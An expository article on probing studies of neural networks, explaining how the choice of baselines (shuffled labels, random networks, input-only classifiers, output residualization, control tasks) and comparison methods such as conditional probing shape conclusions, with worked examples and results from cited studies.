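# How the choice of nuisance baselines decides the outcome of probing studies

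## What a probe measures and why it needs a baseline

In a probing study, a researcher runs a trained neural network on many inputs and records the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, called the target, from those numbers. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers use probes to find out whether a language model's internal state encodes the grammatical role of a word, the truth of a statement, or the chance that the model is about to answer wrongly.

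In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to 2015 studies of word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied it to image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Unlike a thermometer, a probe has no scale for interpreting its readings. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which depends on what the researcher compares it with.

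### From a hidden state to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden state at that layer and position. Many studies probe the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole question but has not begun to answer.

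In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested whether a model's hidden state before it writes any code can predict whether the code will work. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has 36 layers and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers. Di Cicco gave it 444 programming tasks, saved the hidden state at the last prompt token, let the model write its code, and labelled each task by whether the code passed the tests, which it did on 178 tasks.

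A linear probe computes a score from the hidden state h as a weighted sum, s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b. Training adjusts the weights so that tasks with passing code score high and the others low. With 2,560 weights and about 355 training tasks, an unrestricted linear classifier could fit almost any assignment of labels perfectly, so success on the training tasks is weak evidence that the probe works. Researchers therefore test the probe on tasks left out of training. Di Cicco trained on 80% of the tasks and tested on the rest, repeated this over 50 random splits, and chose the layer using only the training portion, since choosing it by test score would have let the test data influence the choice.

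Held-out evaluation fails when the training and test sets are not independent. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that this error inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model. Each source item produced several data rows, and a random split put rows from the same item in both sets.

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose the probe gives three held-out tasks with passing code scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two with failing code scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The passing task scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one pass and one fail (0.4 against 0.6 is the exception), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. On Di Cicco's tasks, a classifier that always predicted failure would have an accuracy of 60% but an AUROC of 0.5, which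 is one reason to prefer AUROC to accuracy. Di Cicco's probe averaged an AUROC of 0.881, while a classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt averaged 0.657.

### Encoding and use

A held-out score of 0.881 shows that a linear function of the hidden state predicts success or, in the field's terms, that the state encodes the target. A probe can't show whether the model uses that information, because a state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists "P is encoded" as a legitimate conclusion of a probing study and "the model uses P" as an illegitimate one.

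A probe can recover a property that the model does not use for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a linguistic property with models whose task did not, and found that probes for the property scored about the same on both. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on strings of nested brackets, where closing a bracket correctly means finding the one opened most recently. A probe recovered the nesting depth from the hidden states with a correlation of about 0.67, but deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014.

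Calling the depth directions unused would still be too strong. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicate that the depth and distance directions help compute the attention pattern in these models, which have only two layers. More generally, Barez and colleagues caution that behaviour can survive a deletion because the network holds the same information in several places.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split in a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke a truth probe down into the features it weighted and removed groups of them from the hidden state. Removing features that also influenced the model's output flipped its true-or-false answer on up to 27% of statements. Removing equally large groups that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random groups flipped 1%.

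The hidden state can also contain information about the correct answer when the model gives the wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of trials that the model had got wrong. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), this can happen because training fits the probe's direction in the hidden state to the labels, whereas the model's output depends on a direction fixed by its final weights. If the state separates the answers along a direction other than the one the output uses, the probe can recover the correct answer even though the model gets it wrong.

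Baselines bear on encoding only. A probe can beat every one of them and still pick up something that the model never uses.

### Four rival explanations

Even the modest claim of encoding has competitors, and researchers have built a family of baselines against each of four.

A probe, or the pipeline around it, might fit any labels it is given. To rule this out, the researcher shuffles the labels among the examples and reruns the procedure. Shuffling destroys any real link between state and target, so a score that stays clearly above chance must come from the procedure. Control tasks use labels that are random but consistent to extend this test to probes that memorize.

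A probe may also score well because the architecture passes the input through. Layers with random weights still transform their input, in ways that can help a linear classifier. In Alain and Bengio's first experiments, on images of handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A random-network baseline measures how much of a probe's score can be reached without training the network.

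A probe may also score well by picking up cues in the prompt rather than the model's state. Kazei (2026) uses a set of 784 questions in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Nearly every question about events after the model's training period names a year, and the model gets most of those wrong, so a classifier that sees only the text can predict some of the errors. Input-only baselines measure how well such a classifier does. For Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei's probe for correct answers beat the strongest of four such baselines by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test folds. A probe that predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly beat its strongest baseline by 7.4 points.

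Finally, the probe may only measure the model's confidence. A language model outputs a probability distribution over the next token, and the entropy of that distribution, a measure of its spread, already helps predict how the answer will turn out. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict which physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. A predictor fitted to output entropy reached an AUROC of 0.727. The hidden-state probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher (95% interval −0.074 to +0.141), so the data don't show that either is better.

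Output residualization controls for the model's confidence within the hidden state. The researcher uses regression to predict each number in the state from the confidence, subtracts the prediction, and trains the probe on the remainder. Di Cicco did the same with prompt length instead of confidence, and the AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842.

The same probe score can have very different margins over these baselines. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) tests whether the hidden states of an AI agent encode which of its actions depend on the results of earlier ones. The probe's AUROC of 0.869 is 0.369 above guessing and 0.114 above the 0.755 reached by an untrained network. It is 0.039 above the 0.830 reached by a decoder that uses only surface features, such as overlapping strings and tool names, and the uncertainty interval around the decoder's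 score extends to 0.898, which is higher than the probe's score.

### The data-processing argument

Surface features are a weak input-only baseline, so it is natural to ask for a stronger one. We can use information theory to find the limit of strengthening the baseline. Let x be the input, h the hidden state and y the target. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I(h;y) = H(y) − H(y|h) is how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about y.

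1. A frozen network computes h from x by a fixed rule, h = f(x).
2. Anyone who has x can therefore work out h, so h adds nothing to x: I(h;y|x) = 0.
3. The information that x and h together carry about y splits up in two equivalent ways: I(x;y) + I(h;y|x) = I(h;y) + I(x;y|h).
4. The term I(h;y|x) is zero and I(x;y|h) cannot be negative, so I(h;y) ≤ I(x;y).

This is the data-processing inequality, and a similar limit applies to probe scores. If g is any probe, then g(f(x)) is itself a function of x. An input-only baseline of unlimited power could therefore compute h with a copy of the whole network, apply the probe and match its score exactly, so no probe can have a positive margin over such a baseline. (Where the researcher reads the state partway through an answer, x includes the tokens generated so far.) Strong baselines can approach this limit in practice. Kirin fine-tuned a language model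 on the same tokens that had produced the hidden states, and the fine-tuned model predicted the correctness of answers about as well as the probe did.

Alain and Bengio pointed out in 2016 that the raw bytes of a photograph contain at least as much information about whether a lion is present as any layer of a network does, but a person looking for the lion needs the picture rather than the bytes. They concluded that networks produce representations that are convenient to use, and that information content in the technical sense doesn't matter here.

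*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) defines probing as the estimation of mutual information and applies this definition to the language model BERT. Under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same hidden states, one can recover the sentence from the states. The inequality then becomes an equality, and BERT's states hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues wrote that, under their definition, searching for syntax in the states is "nonsensical", because the answer is known before the experiment starts. They also concluded, contrary to custom, that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate.

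Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, on identifying parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's states cannot hold less information than the fastText vectors, but the estimates were lower for BERT in six of the languages. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from finite data. They called on the field to define ease of extraction rigorously, but did not attempt to do so themselves.

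In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accepted the inequality but rejected the definition, concluding that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. An encrypted document and its decrypted version carry the same mutual information about the document's topic, because mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Yet a reader without the key can't use the encrypted text. Decryption therefore does useful work, and in their view a network does comparable work on its input.

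In its place they used a theory of usable information that Xu and colleagues had published in 2020. The researcher first fixes a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty H_V(y|h) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve when it predicts y from h, and the usable information is I_V(h→y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y|h). If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality applies again. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. (Conditional probing, the method in the title, measures what the hidden state adds to a baseline's features in these terms.)

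### How much computation the rival gets

A toy case shows the effect of V. Let the input be two random bits, a and b, and let the target y be 1 when they differ. The input determines y, so I(x;y) is one bit. But a linear predictor on a and b has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever its weights, and the linearly usable information is zero. Suppose a network computes a hidden unit that is 1 when the bits differ. A linear probe on that unit has an AUROC of 1.0, which is 0.5 above the linear input-only baseline. If the baseline can also compute the product ab, this margin disappears because y = a + b − 2ab, even though the network and its hidden state are unchanged.

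The dispute of 2020 and 2021 therefore leaves researchers to choose the family V themselves, because no theorem determines the choice. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately did not name a correct family, and treated the choice as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. Later theory supports their premise but does not settle which family to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and shows that deterministic computation can create information in this sense.

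Every baseline limits what a rival explanation of the probe's result can use, whether or not the researcher states the limit. Shuffled labels let the rival explanation use the full flexibility of the probe and its training, but no information about the target. A random network lets it use a complete stack of untrained layers. An input-only baseline lets it use whatever features and classifier the researcher selects. Output residualization lets it use the trained network's entire computation, but only through a few numbers that summarize the output.

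In Di Cicco's study, more flexible classifiers, including a random forest and a small neural network, predicted no better from prompt length than logistic regression did, so 0.657 is probably close to the best score possible from length alone. The probe's higher score of 0.881 is evidence against length as the explanation. Difficulty could still explain it, because the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a baseline with access to their wording might pick up difficulty that a token count misses.

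*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) also used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether a model would answer correctly, but gave its input-only baseline more information, a 3,072-number summary of each question from a separate OpenAI network. On trivia questions like those in the training set, this baseline slightly beat the probe, so a study that tested only on trivia would have found that the hidden state adds nothing. On new subjects, without retraining, the probe beat the best baseline by 10 to 22 AUROC points for questions about notable people and by 5 to 18 for questions about cities.

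## Three ways to compare a probe with a baseline

When a baseline outscores a probe, the hidden state may still contain information that the baseline lacks. For example, the text baseline slightly beat the probe on Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia questions, but a classifier that used both might have beaten either one. Researchers use different calculations to test which source predicts better and whether the hidden state adds anything to the baseline. The same data can give a negative result on one test and a positive result on the other.

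### Subtracting scores, adding features and regressing out

Let B stand for the baseline's features and Perf(z) for the held-out score of a probe that sees the features z. The score can be accuracy, AUROC or any other measure on which higher is better. The simplest comparison trains one probe on the hidden state and another on the baseline's features, and subtracts:

score difference = Perf(h) − Perf(B)

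This is the margin that most studies report. Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, also trains two probes but lets both of them see B:

conditional gain = Perf([B;h]) − Perf([B;0])

This comparison trains one probe on [B;h], the baseline features B followed by the hidden state h, and another on B followed by zeros, so that both inputs have the same size. Training the second probe on B alone also works. The difference between the two probes' scores measures only what the hidden state adds to B, so the hidden state isn't penalized for lacking information that B already supplies.

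The conditional gain exceeds the score difference by Perf([B;h]) − Perf(h), the improvement from adding B to the hidden state. The two measures are therefore equal when the hidden state already contains everything useful in B. When they differ, the gap measures how much useful information from B the network has discarded, or at least made harder for the probe to extract.

Residualization adjusts the data instead of the scores. The probe receives only the remainder h̃ = h − Bβ, where β holds the weights from a least-squares regression of the hidden state h on B. The researcher can instead remove B from the target, ỹ = y − Bγ, or from both. The correlation between the two remainders is called a partial correlation. In brain imaging, *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* predicts traits such as fluid intelligence from scans and compares removing age, head motion and other confounds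 from the scan data, the trait or both.

For linear probes, residualization and conditional probing are exactly related through R², the share of the target's variance that a prediction explains. R² is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction.

1. Least squares leaves h̃ uncorrelated with B.
2. Since h = h̃ + Bβ, a linear probe can make exactly the same predictions from B and h̃ as from B and h.
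3. Uncorrelated predictors explain separate shares of the variance, so R²(B,h) = R²(B) + R²(h̃).
4. Therefore R²(h̃) = R²(B,h) − R²(B), which is the conditional gain.

Removing B from the target as well reduces the total variance but not the amount that h̃ explains, so the squared partial correlation is the conditional gain divided by 1 − R²(B). Removing B from the target alone can give a lower figure, because the parts of the hidden state that vary with B then act as noise.

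### A worked example

Suppose the target is y = s + u, where s is easy to read off the prompt and u takes real computation. The hidden state has two units, h = (s, u + n), where n is noise. The model's output is their sum, o = s + u + n. Let s, u and n be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

The variance of y is 2. The first unit explains 1 of it. Half of the second unit's variance is noise, so the best linear prediction of u from that unit is (u + n)/2, which explains another 0.5. The probe's R² is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75.

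| Baseline | Baseline's R² | Score difference | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0 | 0.75 | no features to add to |
| Input summary containing only s | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random network from which only s is readable | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Strong text model that computes s and u | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| The model's output o | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The hidden state and the probe are the same in every row, yet the score difference ranges from 0.75 to −0.25. Against the strong text model, the negative difference means the text model predicts better than the probe, and the conditional gain of zero means the text model leaves nothing more to explain. Neither number implies that the network failed to compute u, because the second unit holds a noisy copy of it.

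In the last row, the covariance of o with y is 2 and the variance of o is 3, so R²(o) = 2²/(3 × 2) = 0.667. Since o is the sum of the two hidden units, adding it to the hidden state gives a linear probe no new information, and R²(o,h) stays at 0.75. The conditional gain is 0.75 − 0.667 = 0.083.

Regressing o out of the hidden state gives the same figure. Regressing s on o gives a slope of 1/3 and leaves the residual r = s − o/3 = (2s − u − n)/3. Regressing the other unit on o gives a slope of 2/3 and leaves −r, so only one independent number remains. The variance of r is (4 + 1 + 1)/9 = 2/3 and its covariance with y is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, so r explains (1/3)²/(2/3 × 2) = 1/12 of the variance of y, or 0.083.

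If the researcher removes o from the target too, the target's variance falls from 2 to 2/3, and the same r explains (1/3)²/(2/3 × 2/3) = 1/4 of the remaining variance. The partial correlation is the square root of 1/4, or 0.5. A reader would probably find a correlation of 0.5 more impressive than a gain of 0.083, although both describe the same information. Studies that correlate a probe's score with correctness while controlling for the model's confidence report numbers on this larger scale.

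The hidden state adds predictive information to an output computed from it because a probe on the hidden state can reweight the two units. The output gives both units equal weight, whereas the best predictor gives the noisy unit half the weight of the other. A probe on the output can't correct this because it has only the sum of the units.

In this example, the score difference equals the conditional gain except against the strong text model. The two would also differ against a baseline of s if the network's hidden state held only u. The hidden state and s would each have an R² of 0.5, so the score difference would be zero. The conditional gain would be 0.5, because u and s together predict y perfectly.

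### Usable information

Usable information is also called V-information. With log loss as the score, the conditional gain estimates a version of it that takes B as given:

I_V(h→y | B) = H_V(y | B) − H_V(y | B, h)

H_V is again the lowest log loss achievable with the family V. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defined the version without B, and Hewitt and colleagues extended it to several sources of information.

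Both versions require that a predictor be able to ignore any of its inputs. A linear probe meets this condition because it can set weights to zero. A network with a frozen first layer that randomly mixes B with the hidden state h does not, because later layers may be unable to separate them. Under this condition, usable information can't be negative, because a predictor that gains nothing from h can ignore it. A negative conditional gain in log loss must therefore come from imperfect training or limited data, whereas a negative score difference can occur without either.

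Xu and colleagues showed that R² is a special case of usable information. If every predictor in V outputs a bell curve centered on a linear prediction, with variance fixed at 1/2, its log loss equals the squared error plus a constant, and the usable information equals R² times the variance of y. In the worked example, the hidden state carries 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 nats about the target (a nat is about 1.44 bits), of which 0.167 are not available from the output. AUROC can't be converted this way because it depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so a gain in AUROC can differ in size or sign from the gain in log loss.

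*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same conditional quantity to compare two representations with each other.

### Part-of-speech tags in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues first used conditional probing in 2021 to study where language models encode grammatical information. ELMo, a language model from 2018, has an embedding layer that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, followed by two layers that take context into account. Earlier probing studies had found more syntax in the first contextual layer than in the second.

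Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the embedding layer alone is enough to predict most tags. If the second contextual layer lost some information about which word it was processing but kept everything learned from context, a probe on that layer would still score lower.

With the embedding layer as B and linear probes for 17 part-of-speech tags, the score difference fell from 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer to 0.16 at the second, while the conditional gain fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. The gap between the two measures, which reflects the embedding information that the layer has lost, grew from 0.02 to 0.04 bits. So about half of the apparent decline in the score difference came from losing information that the embedding layer already had.

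For labels of grammatical relations between words, conditioning reduced the decline from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. For named entities and sentiment, it had almost no effect. In the first layer, the conditional gain for sentiment (0.17) was below the score difference (0.18). This could not happen with perfectly fitted probes, so differences of 0.01 in these results are probably noise.

The effect was larger in RoBERTa, a 2019 model with twelve contextual layers. Measured by the score difference, part-of-speech information decayed in the later layers. The conditional gain persisted much deeper into the network, and only information that the embedding layer also contained decayed. A study that reported only the score difference would have concluded that the network discards part of speech in its later layers.

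### Conditional gains in 2026

Recent studies have applied conditional probing to whether a model's answers are correct, with baselines that include the question and the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to recall the identifiers of cybersecurity techniques and weaknesses from descriptions, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. They also gave the models multiple-choice questions. Their baseline combined the answer, its format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples.

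On the recall task, a probe on Qwen's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.983 for a classifier that saw only the identifiers and 0.989 for the full baseline. Without these comparisons, the probe's score would look like a clear success. Adding the hidden states to the full baseline raised its AUROC by only 0.0016 (95% interval 0.0006 to 0.0028). A better way of extracting the hidden states raised the probe's AUROC to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline was still only 0.0043. On multiple choice, the probe had a lower AUROC, 0.829, but adding the hidden states to the baseline produced a larger gain, 0.029.

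The gain also depends on how much of the output the baseline covers. Llama usually explains its answers to multiple-choice questions. When Li and colleagues added the full response to a baseline that had contained only the chosen option, the gain for Llama fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

Joining a few baseline features to thousands of hidden-state numbers can also go wrong. In earlier versions of a study of a looped language model, Kirin used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, to compress 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of baseline features. In one dataset, the baseline features kept 0.011% of the weight. The combined probe scored the same as a probe on the hidden states alone, so the supposed conditional gain was just the difference between the hidden-state probe's score and the baseline's.

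Kirin then compressed only the hidden states and added the baseline features afterwards. On 1,164 new logic questions, the old method gave a gain of 0.153 over the model's token probabilities. The gain was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, with the new method and a baseline that included facts about the question, such as its length and proof depth. Since the method and the baseline changed together, the drop does not show how much of the original gain came from question difficulty.

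Li and colleagues avoided the imbalance by fitting a separate classifier to each source of information and then training a final classifier on their scores, so the hidden state entered as a single number. They also checked that the combined baseline was not much worse than any of its parts, because a badly combined baseline inflates the gain. In *Confidence Without Cause*, for example, adding hidden states to a combined model of other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 (−0.001 to 0.137). But output entropy alone reached 0.727, so the model with hidden states improved on it by only 0.045.

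Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran both comparisons on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained in 2022 on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A move can flip the opponent's discs to the mover's colour. Garg's baseline used who had placed a disc on each square and when, but did not compute flips. For a linear probe that labels squares as black, white or empty, the hidden state added no accuracy to this baseline. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, the hidden state added 18 percentage points.

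| Study and task | Baseline | Hidden state | Both | Score difference | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | −0.045 | +0.002 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | −0.056 | +0.004 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | +0.009 | +0.029 |
| Kirin, logic, question facts in baseline | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | +0.002 | +0.053 |
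| Garg, Othello, black or white (accuracy) | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.767 | −0.023 | −0.001 |
| Garg, Othello, mine or theirs (accuracy) | 0.808 | 0.986 | 0.989 | +0.18 | +0.18 |

The disagreement is clearest in the recall rows. Hidden states are a worse error detector than the baseline by score difference, but they add a little to it by conditional gain. Both results are correct. The score difference is the relevant measure for choosing a single detector, and the conditional gain is the relevant measure for testing whether the hidden state carries extra information.

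### What linear residualization leaves behind

Linear regression removes only the linear part of the relationship between B and the hidden state. If B is a yes-or-no variable, subtracting the fitted values gives both groups the same average hidden state but leaves any other difference, such as a wider spread in one group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the averages are equal, no linear predictor of B can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess, but a nonlinear predictor may still recover B.

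Traces of an erased concept can also reappear within subgroups. He and colleagues used a related linear method to erase information about chest tubes from numerical summaries of chest X-rays, but the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports the same pattern for other concepts. It checks for remaining traces with a nonlinear probe and with separate linear probes within each class of the task.

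Even a linear probe can use these traces when the target depends on B in a curved way. Let B be prompt length, centered at zero and symmetrically distributed, and let the target be y = B², so that very short and very long prompts both score high. Suppose one hidden unit also equals B². The correlation between B and B² is zero, so the regression removes nothing, and a probe on this unit still reaches an R² of 1 after residualization. The researcher would report this as predictive power beyond length, although length completely determines the target.

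Conditional probing with linear probes gives the same wrong result, because R²(B) is zero. Adding B² to the baseline's features fixes the error in both methods. More flexible probes also fix it in conditional probing, since the baseline probe can then learn the curve. After linear residualization, however, a more flexible probe can make the error worse by picking up more of the traces of B that the regression left.

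The researcher has to fit the regression weights β on the training folds alone, then use them to subtract Bβ from the hidden states in both the training and the test data. Fitting β on the whole dataset lets the test examples alter the training features, and the resulting bias can push accuracy below chance. Suppose B tracks the target y so closely that the regression leaves a feature with almost no covariance with y across the whole dataset. If the covariance is positive in the training data, it then has to be negative in the test data, so the probe learns the wrong sign.

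Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found below-chance accuracy of this kind in brain-imaging data and in simulations. It disappeared when they repeated the regression within every fold. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, which predicts sex from brain scans while controlling for brain size and age, also found that regression within folds gave estimates closer to performance on new data. Fitting within folds does not solve every problem, however. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage* that removing a confound can itself leak information about it into the features.

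### Scaling the gain by what is left to find

A conditional gain of 0.3 may be most of what was available or a small part of it. Garg therefore adds a ceiling, the R² that the full input x can support, and calls the distance between the baseline and the ceiling the headroom. Dividing the conditional gain by the headroom gives the share of it that the hidden state recovers:

share = (R²(B,h) − R²(B)) / (R²(x) − R²(B))

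In the worked example, the ceiling is 1 if the input determines both s and u. The hidden state then improves on the summary containing s by 0.25 out of a possible 0.5, or half. When the ceiling is 1, this share equals the squared partial correlation.

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, the model has to estimate how much their true effects differ. The target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, and the baseline was each study's reported sampling variance. When Garg moved the largest model to data with more sampling noise, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the share recovered stayed at 0.95. The gain therefore fell because the new data contained less information about the target, not because the representation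 was damaged.

This correction matters when a researcher compares gains across datasets, but it depends on an accurate estimate of the ceiling. If the estimate is too low, the share comes out too high. Garg usually could not estimate the ceiling for the published language-model probes in the reanalysis, and so set it to 1, which can only lower the share for a given baseline.

### Predicting the hidden state from the features

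All of these comparisons predict the target from the hidden state. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction with an "encoding probe", a linear regression that reconstructs the hidden state from several sets of features at once, such as word meaning, syntax and speaker identity. The researcher then drops one set, refits the regression, and records how much the unexplained variance, 1 − R², rises. The rise measures what that set contributes beyond the others.

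For linear methods without regularization, this contribution is zero exactly when the conditional gain is zero, because both depend on the covariance between the residuals of the hidden state and the target after regressing each on B. But the two can differ greatly in size. Suppose one of 100 hidden units equals y and the other 99 hold unrelated noise of the same variance. A linear probe recovers y perfectly, but y explains only 1% of the variance in the hidden state.

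Shen and colleagues found a contrast of this kind in wav2vec2, a speech model. At their best layers, conventional probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, after adjusting for unequal class sizes. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, we can't tell from these scores which property accounts for more of the hidden state. In the encoding probe, phonetic features contributed more than speaker identity. In the top layers of a version fine-tuned to recognize speakers, speaker identity contributed more. Removing it from the encoding probe left almost all of those layers' variance unexplained, while removing phonetic features made little difference, even though a conventional probe could still decode speech sounds there.

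The encoding probe also addresses an old doubt that syntax probes succeed only because words tend to have fixed grammatical roles. In both wav2vec2 and the text model BERT, removing the syntactic features left more variance unexplained, even with word vectors still in the regression. Syntax therefore explained some variance that those word vectors did not, although the word vectors contributed more. This ranking is less certain than the finding that syntax contributes, because the size and richness of each feature set affect how much variance it can explain.

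## Shuffled labels and control tasks

Researchers can also build a baseline by keeping the hidden states and changing the labels. They randomize labels in at least three ways, and the terms "shuffled labels", "control task" and "selectivity" don't reliably indicate which one a paper used.

Suppose a probe separates verbs from other words in a text where "love" occurs three times. If the researcher shuffles the labels across the whole text, each "love" gets the label of a random word. In a control task, one random draw decides the label for all three occurrences. If the researcher shuffles labels only among words at the same position in their sentences, each position keeps its original percentage of verb labels.

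| Control | What the randomization keeps | How a probe can still beat chance |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle across all examples | How common each label is | Only through a fault in the procedure |
| One random label per word | Every occurrence of a word has the same label | By recognizing the word and memorizing its label |
| Shuffle within groups | How common each label is in each group | By recognizing the group |

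### Shuffling across all examples

After a full shuffle of the labels, a probe's held-out score should fall to chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a typical result for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents it is given. Probes on 13 models sorted hidden states into three classes of evidence with accuracies from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, the average accuracy was 0.332, close to the 0.333 expected from guessing.

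A score clearly above chance after shuffling points to a leak. Suppose a researcher keeps the 20 hidden units, out of 2,560, that correlate best with the labels across the whole dataset before splitting off a test set. Some units will correlate by accident with even shuffled labels, in both the training and test data, so the held-out score will exceed chance. The shuffled-label test reveals this leak only if the researcher repeats the selection with the shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a narrower version that shuffles the training labels and leaves the test labels unchanged. This tests whether the probe needs correct training labels, but it would miss a leak from selecting units earlier with the real labels.

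Shuffling labels row by row also misses the kind of leak that Kirin found, where rows from the same source item landed in both the training and test sets. Suppose 100 questions produce ten rows each. After a row-by-row shuffle, rows from the same question no longer share a label, so recognizing the question doesn't help the probe and the score is at chance despite the leak. If the researcher instead assigns one random label to all ten rows of each question, a probe that recognizes the question can score far above chance. Holding out whole questions brings the score back down.

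A probe that beats the plain shuffle shows only that something in the hidden states predicts the target. That could be prompt length, since Di Cicco's token-count classifier also beats guessing. In *Knowing Before Answering*, the control accuracy was between 0.326 and 0.341 for all 13 models, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting one third. The result would look the same if the three classes differed only in document length.

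The plain shuffle can't measure memorization. A very flexible probe may fit every shuffled training label, but it still scores at chance on held-out examples because their labels are unrelated to anything it has memorized. Held-out accuracy can measure memorization only if the random labels follow a rule that applies to both the training set and the test set.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed such a rule for language data. They gave each word in the vocabulary one random label, which it kept in every sentence. They drew these labels in proportion to how often the real ones occur, so that the control task and the real task had similar label frequencies. A probe can learn the control task only by identifying the word from the hidden state and memorizing its label. The best possible accuracy is the share of test words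 that also occur in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags. They compared a linear probe with a probe that has one hidden layer, which lets it combine features nonlinearly.

| Probe for part of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
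|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger nonlinear probe are equally accurate, but the linear probe is much more selective because the nonlinear probe can learn arbitrary labels for words almost as well as real ones. The nonlinear probe could therefore have reached its 97.3% accuracy by memorizing a tag for each word, so that score alone is little evidence that the network represents grammar. The linear probe's score is better evidence, although that probe also memorizes a good deal, since it reaches 71.2% accuracy on random labels.

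The two probes also made different mistakes. The nonlinear probe often tagged the "Systems" in a company name such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suggested that it had picked up separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, and then combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do. But the nonlinear probe was better at telling nouns from adjectives, so its extra flexibility was not all harmful.

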